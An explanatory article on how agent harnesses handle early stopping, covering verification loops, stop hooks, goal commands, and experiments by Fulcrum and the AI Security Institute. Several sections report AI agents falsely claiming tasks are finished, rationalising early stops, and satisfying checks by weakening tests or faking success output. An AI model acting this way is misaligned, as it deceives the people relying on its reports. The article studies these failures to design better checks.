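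Wang and colleagues also found a much larger effect in a set of scripted tasks. Nine models claimed completion at 6.2% of the checkpoints where work remained. The rate rose to 64.4% when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. An agent could reasonably conclude that its own part was over, so 64.4% is a poor estimate of how often agents make false claims in ordinary work. The result does show how easily the surrounding instructions can change what an agent counts as finished.

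In another test, agents completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks when the harness used their own progress markers to decide when to end a run than when it ended the run once they stopped calling tools. Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of the runs that relied on markers, while 22.7% ended because the agent left the marker out. The two groups also had different instructions, so the marker may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues advise against letting a model's reports alone control when a run ends.

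### Intercepting the stop

A harness that checks the work follows four steps:

1. The agent tries to stop, by calling the submit tool or by sending a message without a tool call.
2. The harness holds the run open.
3. A check outside the agent examines the work.
4. If the work passes, the harness ends the run. If it fails, the harness sends a continuation message, and the agent resumes with its history and whatever budget remains.

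In pseudocode:

```
resumes = 0
unchanged = 0
previous = none

repeat:
    run the agent until it tries to stop or hits a limit
    if it hit a limit:          record "limit" and end

    save a copy of the workspace
    result, unmet = check(workspace)

    if result is PASS:          record "verified" and end
    if result is CANNOT TELL:   record "unverified" and end

    if workspace == previous:   unchanged = unchanged + 1
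    else:                       unchanged = 0
    if unchanged == 2 or resumes == 5:
                                record "rejected" and end

    previous = workspace
    resumes = resumes + 1
    send "Not yet met: " + unmet + ". Please continue."
```

*Bounded Loops* (2026), which sets out guarantees that a harness should provide, includes a rule that the agent's final message has no influence on the result. It also separates a verdict that the work is wrong from one that the check was inconclusive. If the test server is down, for example, sending the agent back would make it look for a fault that may not exist.

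Caps stop the loop from running forever. The caps here are arbitrary, but real systems use similar limits. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes a loop for improving test coverage that ends when it succeeds, makes no progress for two rounds, or reaches a maximum number of turns. *SemaPLC* (2026), a system that writes programs for industrial controllers, allows two repair attempts for each check. Whenever the agent edits the program, the harness cancels every earlier pass, because a repair for one check can break something that had passed another.

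### Checks that a claim can't satisfy

Tests are the simplest outside check. For the company's 60 help pages, the harness could run the commands and open the links itself. The agent would have to make the pages work to pass, because its own report doesn't affect the test results.

Keeping a list of features or tasks in a file makes it harder for an agent to mistake part of a job for the whole. In *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, Osmani describes breaking a software project into many small tasks and running an agent in a loop to do them one at a time. If the agent marks the items itself, an item marked "correct" is still only a claim, so the harness should run the test for each item before accepting the mark. The harness should also keep its own copy of the 60 page names, because the agent could otherwise shorten the job by deleting items.

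Checking the logs takes even less work. On AppWorld, Advani found that in runs ending in a false claim of success, the agent tended to read information repeatedly without changing anything. If the task was to place an order and the agent never sent one, a program can reject the claim. Passing this check proves little, because the agent may have ordered the wrong thing.

Many tasks have requirements that a simple program can't test, so developers often use another language model as a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability depends heavily on whether it only reads the transcript or also runs the work. Advani had five models read τ²-bench transcripts and measured how well they separated false successes from true ones. The best scored 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the reviewers the full task specification didn't help, and they tended to judge a run successful if its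 closing message was confident. The newest reviewers tested were of Claude Sonnet 4.5's generation, so current models may do better, but a transcript can still omit information needed to judge the work.

A reviewer that runs the work can find faults the agent never looked for. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding models a separate critic, a cheaper model that started with a fresh context. The critic could run its own tests in the agent's workspace but was not allowed to change the work.

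In one task, the agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in lines containing an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5 tested its pattern and declared the task complete. The critic tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed the date. The harness returned this finding to the agent, which spent about a dozen turns fixing the pattern, and the final version passed. In the comparison run without a critic, the same model failed the task even though its solution passed all 39 tests it ran itself.

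### What the check may reveal

A rejection gives the agent information, and in an evaluation that information may be part of the answer. Suppose a puzzle has 20 possible answers, and the harness consults the hidden scorer after each submission. An agent that guesses without repeating itself succeeds with probability

m / 20

after m submissions, which is 5% for one guess and 50% for ten. The score rises without any improvement in the agent's ability, and with a large enough budget the agent can keep submitting until something passes.

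If the harness sends even a bland message such as "please continue" only after a wrong answer, the agent can infer that its answer was wrong. A harness without an independent check can avoid this by sending the same message after every first attempt to stop, whether the work is right or wrong.

A check based only on requirements stated in the task can safely reveal more, because the agent could have run the same check itself. It is fair to tell the agent that the second command on page 12 returns an error, but not to give it the corrected command if finding that was part of the task.

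Zhang and colleagues told their critic to judge only the task's own requirements and never to search for hidden grading tests. They also asked it to explain how to fix each fault. That is sensible in a product, but in an evaluation a capable critic could do the difficult part of the task and leave the agent only to apply the fix. An evaluator who wants to measure the agent alone should remove that instruction and still report the result as the score of an agent with a critic.

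### PaperBench and the agent that couldn't submit

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) tested what happens when a harness takes away the agent's means of stopping. The models it tested are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The design is still instructive because the same models attempted the same tasks with and without a way to stop.

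Agents had up to 12 hours to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch, including the code and the experiments. They attempted each of 20 papers three times. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 requirements, and a language model graded each submission against them. The score is the weighted share of requirements met.

The standard harness, BasicAgent, ran until the agent ended the task or time ran out. To discourage early endings, the researchers had renamed the submit tool "end task" and told agents in the system prompt to keep working until the time limit and not to stop before they had replicated every result. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still often finished early, saying they had completed the replication or met a problem they couldn't solve.

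Models usually justified ending early by claiming that the instructions asked for only a partial replication. This was wrong, since the task description asked for as many of the core contributions as possible and another part of the instructions forbade stopping early. But the claim had some basis, because the task description also said that the agent might not complete everything and promised partial credit.

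The researchers then built IterativeAgent, which had no submit tool. It prompted the model to take only the next step towards replicating the paper, and repeated the prompt if the model replied without a tool call. They ran three of the six models with it.

| Model | BasicAgent, up to 12 hours | IterativeAgent, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not run |
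| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not run |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not run |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The score more than tripled for o3-mini and nearly doubled for o1, so the BasicAgent results had greatly understated what these two models could do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell. It was the only model that hadn't often stopped early, so it had less to gain from losing the submit tool, and Starace and colleagues concluded that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspected that Claude would beat o1 if they removed its ability to stop but otherwise left BasicAgent unchanged. They didn't test this, so we don't know how much of the gain came from removing the submit tool and how much from asking for one step at a time.

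Although o1 was forced to keep working, extra time added little to its score. It scored 26.0% in 36 hours, only 1.6 points more than in 12 hours. On the papers that human experts also attempted, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

The effect also depends on the type of work, and o1 improved only at writing code. With IterativeAgent, it met 43.3% of the requirements for writing code, up from 19.5%. Its score for running that code successfully was 4.5%, compared with 5.7% before, and it matched none of the papers' results under either harness.

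### Hooks, goal modes and outer loops

Removing the submit tool prevents an agent from ending the run even when it has finished the task. Other designs let the run end, but differ in what must happen first.

| Design | What ends the run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No submit tool | The budget | A finished agent has to keep going |
| Fixed continuation message | The agent, when it stops again | The same message goes to good and bad work |
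| Stop hook that runs tests | A passing check or a cap | The hook may be faulty or the tests weak |
| Goal mode | A model's judgement | The model may believe a false claim |
| Plain outer loop | A person, a cap or an added check | The loop can't recognise finished work |

A harness that answers a claim of completion with a fixed message usually needs a rule for when the agent may stop. One harness in *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) prompts the agent to verify its work the first time it signals completion, then automatically accepts the next signal. This prevents an endless loop of checks, but an agent can ignore the request and stop by signaling completion again.

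A stop hook, like the script in Laurenzo's Claude Code sessions, can be stricter. Sarajčić (2026) explains in *The agent said it ran the checks* that an agent given a written instruction to run the tests has to remember it, choose the right command, read the result correctly and report it honestly, while a hook runs the tests regardless.

Hooks need testing too. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a hook that fails lets the action go ahead on most events, so a crashed checker could let unfinished work through. A faulty hook can also block every attempt to stop. Mensch's *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem* describes this happening at a company that had come to rely on hooks. Scripts can check a flag provided by Anthropic, "stop_hook_active", to keep the agent from continuing indefinitely.

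The harness should save the hook's verdict separately from the agent's report. Sarajčić found that OpenAI's Codex could report a completed turn and return a success exit code even after its stop checks had failed and used up their allowance. A script that reads only the exit code would record such a run as a success.

The plain outer loop is older and simpler. The developer Geoffrey Huntley demonstrated it to about 15 engineers in San Francisco on June 19, 2025, and published it the next month, according to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*. A few lines of shell script start a coding agent with a prompt, wait for it to exit, and start it again with the same prompt. The files stay in place, but each agent begins with an empty context and has to work out from the files what remains to be done. The loop starts another agent regardless of why the previous one stopped.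 It can't detect when the work is done, so someone has to add a test or stop it by hand.

In 2026, developers of coding tools built versions of this loop into their products. The blogger Simon Willison reported on April 30 that Codex had gained a "/goal" command, which keeps the agent working until it judges that it has reached the goal or uses up its token budget. According to Inventive HQ, Claude Code added a command of the same name on May 11. Unlike Huntley's loop, these commands normally continue the same session, so the agent keeps its history.

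The two tools differ in who decides whether the goal has been met. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* states that Codex stops when it is confident it has reached the stopping condition, so a false claim of completion can still end the run. The guide recommends naming one objective, the commands that prove progress and the condition for stopping, which makes the agent less likely to misjudge whether it has finished.

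According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, Claude Code uses a separate small, fast model to check whether the agent has met a completion condition. After each turn, this model reads the condition and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent gets the reason as guidance for its next turn. The "impossible" verdict lets the agent stop working on a task that nobody could complete.

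This evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it has the same limitation as the transcript readers in Advani's study. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a condition that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a test command that exits without an error. A test's output is much better evidence than the agent's summary of it. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a weaker check for its Hermes agent, in which the judging model decides from the agent's last response, with a cap on the number of turns. When a reliable test exists, a stop hook that runs it is safer than either method.

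### Which message works best

Zhang and colleagues compared several designs for sending an agent back to work, using about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line, and SWE-bench Verified. Each of the seven models attempted every task three times with each design. Without any extra checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives the change in percentage points for some of the designs.

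| What happens when the agent tries to stop | Terminal-Bench, average | Terminal-Bench, worst and best model | SWE-bench Verified, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to reread its changes | +0.7 | −8.3 to +10.7 | +0.5 |
| Asked to run and check its work | +2.6 | −10.7 to +12.0 | −0.5 |
| Told the task is not complete | +4.0 | −2.4 to +10.7 | +5.3 |
| Critic sees the task and the changes | +6.9 | −1.2 to +19.0 | +6.6 |
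| Critic sees the agent's full history as well | +9.5 | +4.8 to +15.5 | +3.9 |

Asking the agent to reread its work achieved almost nothing. The flat rejection did more. Every agent, whether its work was right or wrong, received a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had been run. Most agents acted as if the message were true. When it looked like a message from the user, agents went on to change files in 86–96% of the rejected Terminal-Bench runs. Rejection also raised costs on Terminal-Bench by 60–76%.

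The critics did better than a request to reread and cost less, adding 13–25% to costs on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. They used a cheap model, and agents resumed work only when the critic had found a fault. With so few tasks, small differences between rows could be chance, and the two critics' order reversed on the second benchmark. Their advantage over a request to reread is more convincing because it appears on both benchmarks.

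### When sending the agent back does harm

Some agents stop again without doing anything, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in SkillHorizon when the harness prompted it to confirm or continue. Repeating the message is unlikely to help and uses more tokens. Claude Code ends a goal loop after several consecutive turns without tool use, and the pseudocode above stops when the workspace hasn't changed. The evaluator should record these runs separately, because an agent that repeats its answer may have stopped too early or may be right that nothing more can be done.

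More work can also spoil a correct result. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to set up a server that published web pages from two branches of a repository. Kimi-K2.7-Code did this, and the harness then prompted it to recheck its work. The agent tested the server by publishing test content, left that content in place and failed the task. The same model had passed in a run without the prompt to recheck.

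The effect on the average score depends on how good the agent already was. Let a be the share of runs that are correct at the first stop, r the chance that further work repairs a wrong result, and d the chance that it damages a correct one. If every agent has to continue, then

change in score = (1 − a) × r − a × d

Suppose a continuation message leads the agent to repair 20% of its wrong results (r) and damage 5% of its correct ones (d). An agent that was right 55% of the time gains about 6 percentage points, while one that was right 90% of the time loses 2.5 because it has few errors to repair and many correct results to damage. A message that helped last year's model may therefore hurt its successor on the same tasks. An accurate check avoids most of the damage because it rarely sends correct work back.

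An evaluator who saves a copy of the workspace each time the agent tries to stop can score the first and last copies and report both. The two scores show how well the agent does by default and how well it does when sent back to work. Using the hidden scorer to choose the better copy would inflate the result, just as allowing unlimited guesses would.

Finally, an agent can satisfy the check without doing the job, for example by weakening a test or printing a line that looks like a successful result. The harness should run the tests itself and keep them where the agent can't edit them. Anthropic suggests adding constraints to a goal, such as leaving other test files unmodified. *SemaPLC* compares reported results with the log of tool calls and checks that the delivered file is identical to the one that last compiled.

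An honest agent can also pass a check that is too weak. Kimi-K2.7-Code was asked to fix the layout of a document. It confirmed that the document compiled but missed that some of its word substitutions broke the rules. A stop hook that checked only whether the document compiled would have accepted the work.

Checks can weaken as a project changes. *Bounded Loops* notes that someone complains when a check starts rejecting good work, but nobody does when it starts accepting bad work. The paper proposes rerunning each check on a fixed set of examples as the project develops, to find out whether it still catches the faulty ones.

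## Prompts, forced continuation and fresh starts compared in one experiment

When the task is to get the highest possible score, a harness can't check whether the agent has finished, so the agent has to judge when to stop. *Agents are under-elicited*, a June 2026 post from Fulcrum, a research group that studies long-running agents, tested several remedies for early stopping on one such task. Most of the experiments used the same model, which makes the remedies easier to compare than in most published evidence.

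### Learning what a hidden judge rewards

In the task from *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), an agent must work out what a judge rewards in poems without seeing the judge's rubric. The agent writes a prompt with guidelines for poems and chooses a batch size. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes that many poems from the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores them against the hidden rubric. Each scored poem uses one label from the run's fixed budget. The agent studies the scores, revises its prompt and tries again. When it submits a final prompt, the harness tests that prompt on new topics.

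There are five rubrics, each guided by the style of a poet, such as Milton. They award points for separate features and give partial credit, so a half-right guess still moves the score. Some judges are harsher than others, so the researchers put all the scores on one scale:

normalised score = (S − blind) / (rubric-visible − blind)

S is the judge's mean score, "blind" is the mean for poems written without guidance, and "rubric-visible" is the mean for poems written with the rubric in view. An agent that learns nothing scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen the rubric scores 1. Scores above 1 are possible.

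In one run, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of 1,000 labels to learn the Milton judge's preferences. It began by testing broad styles, and high Romantic verse scored 4.1 against 3.3 for a generic "skilled poet". It then looked for features that might explain the high scores, added the promising ones to its prompt, and tested them. After 36 batches, it submitted a prompt that averaged 6.19 on new topics and closed 91% of the gap. Those batches used 478 labels, less than half the budget.

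### Efficiency and propensity

Fulcrum gave Opus 4.6 budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. The agent used most of each of the two smaller budgets, but with 10,000 labels it stopped after about 2,600 on average, leaving 74% unused.

The researchers split a run's performance into efficiency, the gain per unit of resource, and propensity, the amount of the resource the agent uses before it stops. If every label were worth the same, the score would be one multiplied by the other. The numbers in this table are invented:

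| Agent | Gain per 1,000 labels | Labels used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Twice as efficient | 0.2 | 3,000 | 0.6 |
| Twice the propensity | 0.1 | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.2 | 6,000 | 1.2 |

The last score is suspicious because it is well above what an agent could expect from seeing the rubric. Real curves flatten as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose instead (again with invented numbers) that the first 1,000 labels add 0.4 and each further 1,000 adds half as much as the previous one. An agent that stops after 1,000 labels scores 0.4. An equally skilled agent that follows the same curve to 4,000 labels scores 0.75, but its average gain per 1,000 labels drops from 0.40 to 0.19, so it looks half as efficient only because it kept going.

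The same thing happens with Fulcrum's real figures. With 10,000 labels, the default runs had reached 0.46 on their training batches when they stopped at about 2,600 labels, or 0.18 per 1,000. The runs with the best combination of remedies reached 0.71 at about 9,800 labels, or 0.07 per 1,000. Yet Fulcrum's plot shows the second group climbing more steeply. A fairer comparison takes both curves at the same number of labels:

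efficiency gain = s₁(x₀) − s₀(x₀)

propensity gain = s₁(x₁) − s₁(x₀)

Here s₀ is the default agent's curve and x₀ is the point where it stops, while s₁ and x₁ are the same quantities for the agent with the remedy. The two gains add up to the whole difference, but the split is somewhat arbitrary. It measures how much the extra labels helped the agent with the remedy, and we don't know how much they would have helped the default agent, which never used them.

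### Telling the agent that a high score is possible

The first two remedies were prompts. The "learnability" prompt told the agent that it could learn the task from the feedback, that a near-perfect prompt existed (scoring around 9, for example), and that a score of about 4 was far from the best. The "strategy" prompt gave general advice to look for qualitatively different hypotheses, inspect high- and low-scoring examples, run controlled comparisons and validate discoveries.

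With 1,000 labels, the learnability text substantially raised Opus 4.6's scores. Fulcrum makes no similar claim for the strategy text alone, but used both texts in most later experiments because it had already run many of them that way. The learnability text alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412, a larger increase than for Opus.

With a budget of 10,000 labels, agents given both texts scored higher than the default agents despite stopping at fewer labels. They used about 1.3 times as many tokens and seem to have reasoned more about each batch. An evaluator who measured only the unused labels would have concluded that the prompt made early stopping slightly worse.

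Fulcrum also tried a long system prompt that urged the agent to really try and explained what that meant, without referring to the task. It had no positive effect, whereas information about what was achievable helped. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of the two approaches, but Fulcrum reports the prompt's failure in only one sentence and adds that the method might work with more effort put into it.

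It is less certain that the information was true for every judge. If b is the Milton judge's mean score for poems written without guidance, the Fable 5 run implies that poems written with the rubric in view score

b + (6.19 − b) / 0.91

That is about 6.5 if b is 3.3, the score of the run's first generic prompt, and at most 6.8, if b is zero. A prompt that averages 9 might still exist, since seeing the rubric doesn't guarantee the best possible poems, but the Milton figures are no reason to expect one. The prompt may have worked partly because it set too high a target. Fulcrum did not test a deliberately false version, or a judge that no agent could satisfy, so the experiment can't show what an agent does when it believes a false message of this kind.

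### Four ways to keep the agent going

The other remedies changed the harness.

| Remedy | When the harness acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| "Work harder" loop | The agent submits | Saves the submission and tells the same agent to look for improvements |
| Submission gate | The agent submits | Saves the submission and says the final evaluation unlocks once 95% of the labels are spent |
| Handoff | The agent submits | Ends the agent and starts a fresh one in the same workspace, with the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results |
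| Aggressive compaction | Every 40,000 tokens | Summarises the history, keeping about the last 5,000 tokens |

The "work harder" loop sends agents a fixed continuation message, which soon stopped getting them to do more work. In 13 of the 15 runs with 10,000 labels, the agent claimed that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas, then kept answering the messages without using any more labels. One agent wrote that it had "exhausted all productive avenues" after using 3,400 labels. On average, these runs had more than half their labels left. Fulcrum describes traces of frustration in the agents' messages, but a simpler explanation is that the agents could see a long record of failed variations and had no new information. Many of the claims of exhaustion were probably wrong, since the same model scored higher on average with handoffs.

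The gate solved the problem of unspent labels, but agents that could see how many labels they still had to spend began to submit very large batches late in the run, rescoring prompts they had already tested. They used nearly the whole budget and gained little from doing so.

Rescoring is useful up to a point, because it shows whether a prompt is good or was merely lucky. The uncertainty in a batch's mean score is

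standard error = σ / √n

where σ is the spread of scores between poems and n is the number of poems. If σ were 1.5 (an invented figure), a batch of 15 would have an error of 0.39, a batch of 200 an error of 0.11 and a batch of 2,000 an error of 0.03. Going from 15 to 200 could settle which of two prompts is better. The next 1,800 labels would hardly ever change the decision, and the agent could have spent them on new ideas. A gated run therefore looks excellent on unused allowance while hiding the same early stop. The number of different prompts the agent tested would be a better sign of continued effort.

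Handoff and compaction did best. With 10,000 labels, handoff combined with the two prompts raised the final score from 0.47 to 0.85, and the agents used about 98% of the budget. Fulcrum found that this combination improved the final result for each of the five judges. Without the prompts, the harness changes had a smaller effect, and handoff had the largest of these.

Compaction's success is more surprising, because compaction doesn't send the agent back to work when it tries to submit. This suggests that a long history itself makes the agent more inclined to stop, which would fit the "context anxiety" that Cognition and Anthropic saw in an earlier Claude model.

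A more elaborate design failed. Fulcrum tried a manager agent that divided the budget among subagents and watched their results, and saw no improvement.

### Why fresh starts helped

To test whether handoff helped only by making agents spend more labels, Fulcrum used budgets small enough that agents already spent nearly all of them. With a budget of 1,000 labels, it ran five agents in succession, telling each that its budget was 200 and letting it spend them and submit before the next one started. Scores rose although total label use barely changed. Compaction also helped at this budget. With 100 labels, stages of 10 scored higher than stages of 20, and both scored higher than a single run.

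Agents in the staged and compacted runs used about 2.4 times as many tokens as agents with the same prompt and an ordinary history. When Fulcrum plotted scores against tokens instead of labels, the curves rose at about the same rate, but the staged and compacted runs went on for longer. So the gain counts as efficiency if the resource is labels, but for an evaluator with a token budget it counts as propensity, because fresh starts made the agent more persistent and there is little sign that they made its thinking more productive.

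Agents can use more tokens without doing more useful work. In a training campaign described in *T1* (2026), a study of agents that work on the command line, a faulty setting caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Fulcrum's agents can't mainly have been repeating themselves, because their scores on new topics rose, but an evaluator who adopts compaction should check for repeated work.

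A fresh start also changes several things at once. The new agent has a short history, but it also reads a summary of someone else's work, which it can question. In the staged runs, its stated budget is small, which might make it more careful with each label. Compaction helped without changing the stated budget, so the small budget can't be the whole explanation.

Agents may also get stuck on one idea. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% (about 8 problems), a team of four solved 57%, and a system that worked in phases solved 78% (about 18). They credit the improvement to escaping "idea basins", in which a system stays on one line of reasoning. Their system also had a team check each promising answer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fresh starts either.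 *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), in which one model repeatedly rewrites the harness of a smaller one, also recommends several independent searches over a single long one at the same cost. It warns that a model without a log of earlier attempts tends to rediscover similar fixes. Fulcrum's handoff avoids that by passing on every past result.

To separate these explanations, an evaluator could replace the agent at each submission but give the successor the complete history instead of a summary. If scores stayed high, the length of the history would matter less than Fulcrum thinks. A second version could keep the short summary but leave out the predecessor's conclusions, to see whether successors do better without them.

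Stages can also be too short. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that split its budget evenly among four parts of a harness. The parts had a combined potential gain of 0.164, but the full method achieved only 0.015 because some parts got too little budget to test and accept a single change. These were parallel parts, not successive stages, but a ten-label stage faces a similar limit if scores are noisy. Ten-label stages may have worked for Fulcrum because each successor inherited the earlier scores.

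The effect of a restart also depends on what the harness discards. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, found that agents took fewer steps as a task went on. When the researchers reset the code environment once partway through, accuracy improved on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and fell where it had been doing well. Some of that pattern could be chance, since unusually good or bad results tend to be less extreme on a second attempt. The reset was also the opposite of a handoff, which keeps the files and clears the conversation. Still, restarting an agent that has built up good work carries a risk, which Fulcrum's task largely avoids because it keeps past scores in neat files.

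### How far the result carries

The evidence comes from one family of tasks, with five judges and several runs per judge. Runs with the same judge are likely to be similar, so 15 runs provide less evidence than 15 separate tasks would. The improvement on all five judges is reassuring, because if the remedies did nothing and each judge had an even chance of showing improvement, all five would improve about 3% of the time (1/2⁵). However, all five judges were the same model, Opus 4.6, which was also the agent in most of the experiments. An agent may be better at guessing what a judge rewards when both are the same model.

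Girit and colleagues chose the task because scores rise smoothly with more labels. That makes it good for measuring effort, but persistence is also more likely to raise the score here than on a puzzle with a single hidden answer.

On some tasks, agents do use their whole budget. Sonthalia and colleagues took the 21 runs that had exhausted their 5 million tokens and reran them without the cutoff. Some agents improved substantially, but the extra tokens were not enough to match the underlying model's own performance on the whole workload. Those agents needed better methods or better budgeting. A handoff triggered by submission would never have started, because they hadn't submitted anything.

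The effect of a helpful prompt is also hard to predict from one task to the next. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) gave hints to three Claude 5.5 models on 66 tasks in which they had to estimate quantities using an inaccurate simulator. Telling the models that their ranges were too narrow because they assumed the simulator was right changed nothing. Telling them a strategy that another model had used cut the median error by a factor of 2.5 for Opus and Sonnet and 1.5 for Haiku. But the models also narrowed their ranges, so the ranges contained the true value hardly more often than before. The warning's lack of effect contrasts with Fulcrum's experiment, where a plain statement about what was achievable had a large effect.

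No independent group appears to have repeated the Fulcrum experiment. Fulcrum's own GPT-5.5 result covers only the learnability text, so the evidence for handoff and compaction comes from Opus 4.6, which newer Claude models have since replaced. Fable 5 did better than the other models with small budgets, but it improved no further with the largest budget and ended at about the level of Opus 4.6. Fulcrum did not report whether a fresh start would have helped it.

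## Setting a token budget and showing it to the agent

When Fulcrum raised its agents' budget from 1,000 labels to 10,000, the agents left most of the extra labels unused. Whether a larger budget helps when an agent stops early depends on what "budget" means, and the word has three common meanings.

| Meaning | How it works | Likely effect on an agent that stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The harness counts tokens, time or tool calls and ends the run at a limit, which the agent may not know | None |
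| Displayed figure | The prompt or a running counter gives the agent its total or remaining allowance | Disputed |
| Effort setting | The developer provides an option, such as "low" or "high", that changes how much the model reasons and acts | Often a longer run |

Token ceilings are also easy to confuse with each other. In AISI's Inspect framework, "token_limit" caps the whole run and "max_tokens" caps a single reply from the model, so raising one does not raise the other.

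### When a higher ceiling changes nothing

Suppose an agent doesn't know its ceiling B and would stop by itself after x tokens. The length of the run is whichever is smaller, so

score = s(min(B, x))

where s is the curve of score against tokens. An agent that submits after 400,000 tokens gets the same score with a ceiling of 1 million as with 10 million.

Raising the token limit can therefore help only the runs that hit the old limit before solving the task. If 4% of runs did so, a higher limit can add at most 4 percentage points to the success rate.

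*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and two universities, found this with a web-search agent. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and capped the number of searches. The agent averaged 7.9 searches per question with a cap of 10, 13.8 with a cap of 30, and 14.2 with a cap of 100. The last increase more than tripled the cap but added less than half a search per question. Accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%, but results at the largest cap varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs, so part of the rise could be chance.

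### The AI Security Institute's test of larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides the broadest evidence on token ceilings. The researchers ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with ceilings of 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. Each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. They also reanalysed earlier runs on two cybersecurity tests, with ceilings of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

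The harness made it hard for an agent to end a run early. It compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, so a full context window didn't end the run. The agent could also submit up to 999 times, and after each attempt the harness prompted it to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In the condition without feedback, the agent saw only the message "Your answer has been saved". In the condition with feedback, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one.

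This could have produced endless resubmissions of the same answer, so the researchers added a guard. When an agent submitted three or more times in a row without using another tool, a separate model compared the answers, and the harness ended the run if they were equivalent. (On FrontierMath, the guard allowed other tool calls in between.)

The gains in this table are in percentage points, averaged over the models and both conditions.

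| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Ceiling in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain after the first submission | Runs with feedback that hit the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64K | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 | 17.3 | 4.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 13.2% |
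| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 | 14.4 | 0.3% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16K | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 | 14.2 | 0.5% |

The gain per tenfold increase is the gain from the larger budget divided by log₁₀(ceiling / usual budget). This adjustment matters most for Terminal-Bench, where the raw gain was only 1.3 points but the ceiling was only 1.4 times the usual budget. Per tenfold increase, the score rose almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. The gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable, because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

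The last column shows the most that a still higher token ceiling could add under the same rules. On SWE-Bench Pro the maximum is 0.3 points, because almost no unsolved run was still going when the tokens ran out. On Terminal-Bench it is 13.2 points.

Most of the other failures were a kind of early stop. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31.0% of the runs with feedback ended because the agent submitted at least three times in a row without running any commands in between, although the harness had marked each submission wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share was 46.2%. These agents had millions of tokens left and had been explicitly invited to try something different. They may have had no better idea, but Fulcrum's results suggest that a fresh agent might have found one.

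McFadyen and colleagues tested a version of that by dividing each budget among ten independent runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Compared with one long run, this raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench. The gains on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro were under 3 points. Newer models tended to benefit less, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath.

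### What counts as solved

The gains after the first submission depend on a generous scoring rule that counts a run as solved if any of its submissions is correct. Suppose the correct answer is 23, and an agent without feedback submits 17, then 23, then 17 again. The run counts as solved, but the agent doesn't know which answer was right, and a user would probably receive 17. Under this rule, the success curve can't fall even when the agent replaces correct answers with wrong ones.

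McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this mattered by scoring each no-feedback run on only its first or last submission. Solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models usually kept a correct solution once they had one.

Some of the gain with feedback may also come from repeated guessing, although the researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to limit this. On that benchmark, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and HealthBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the agent eventually succeeded.

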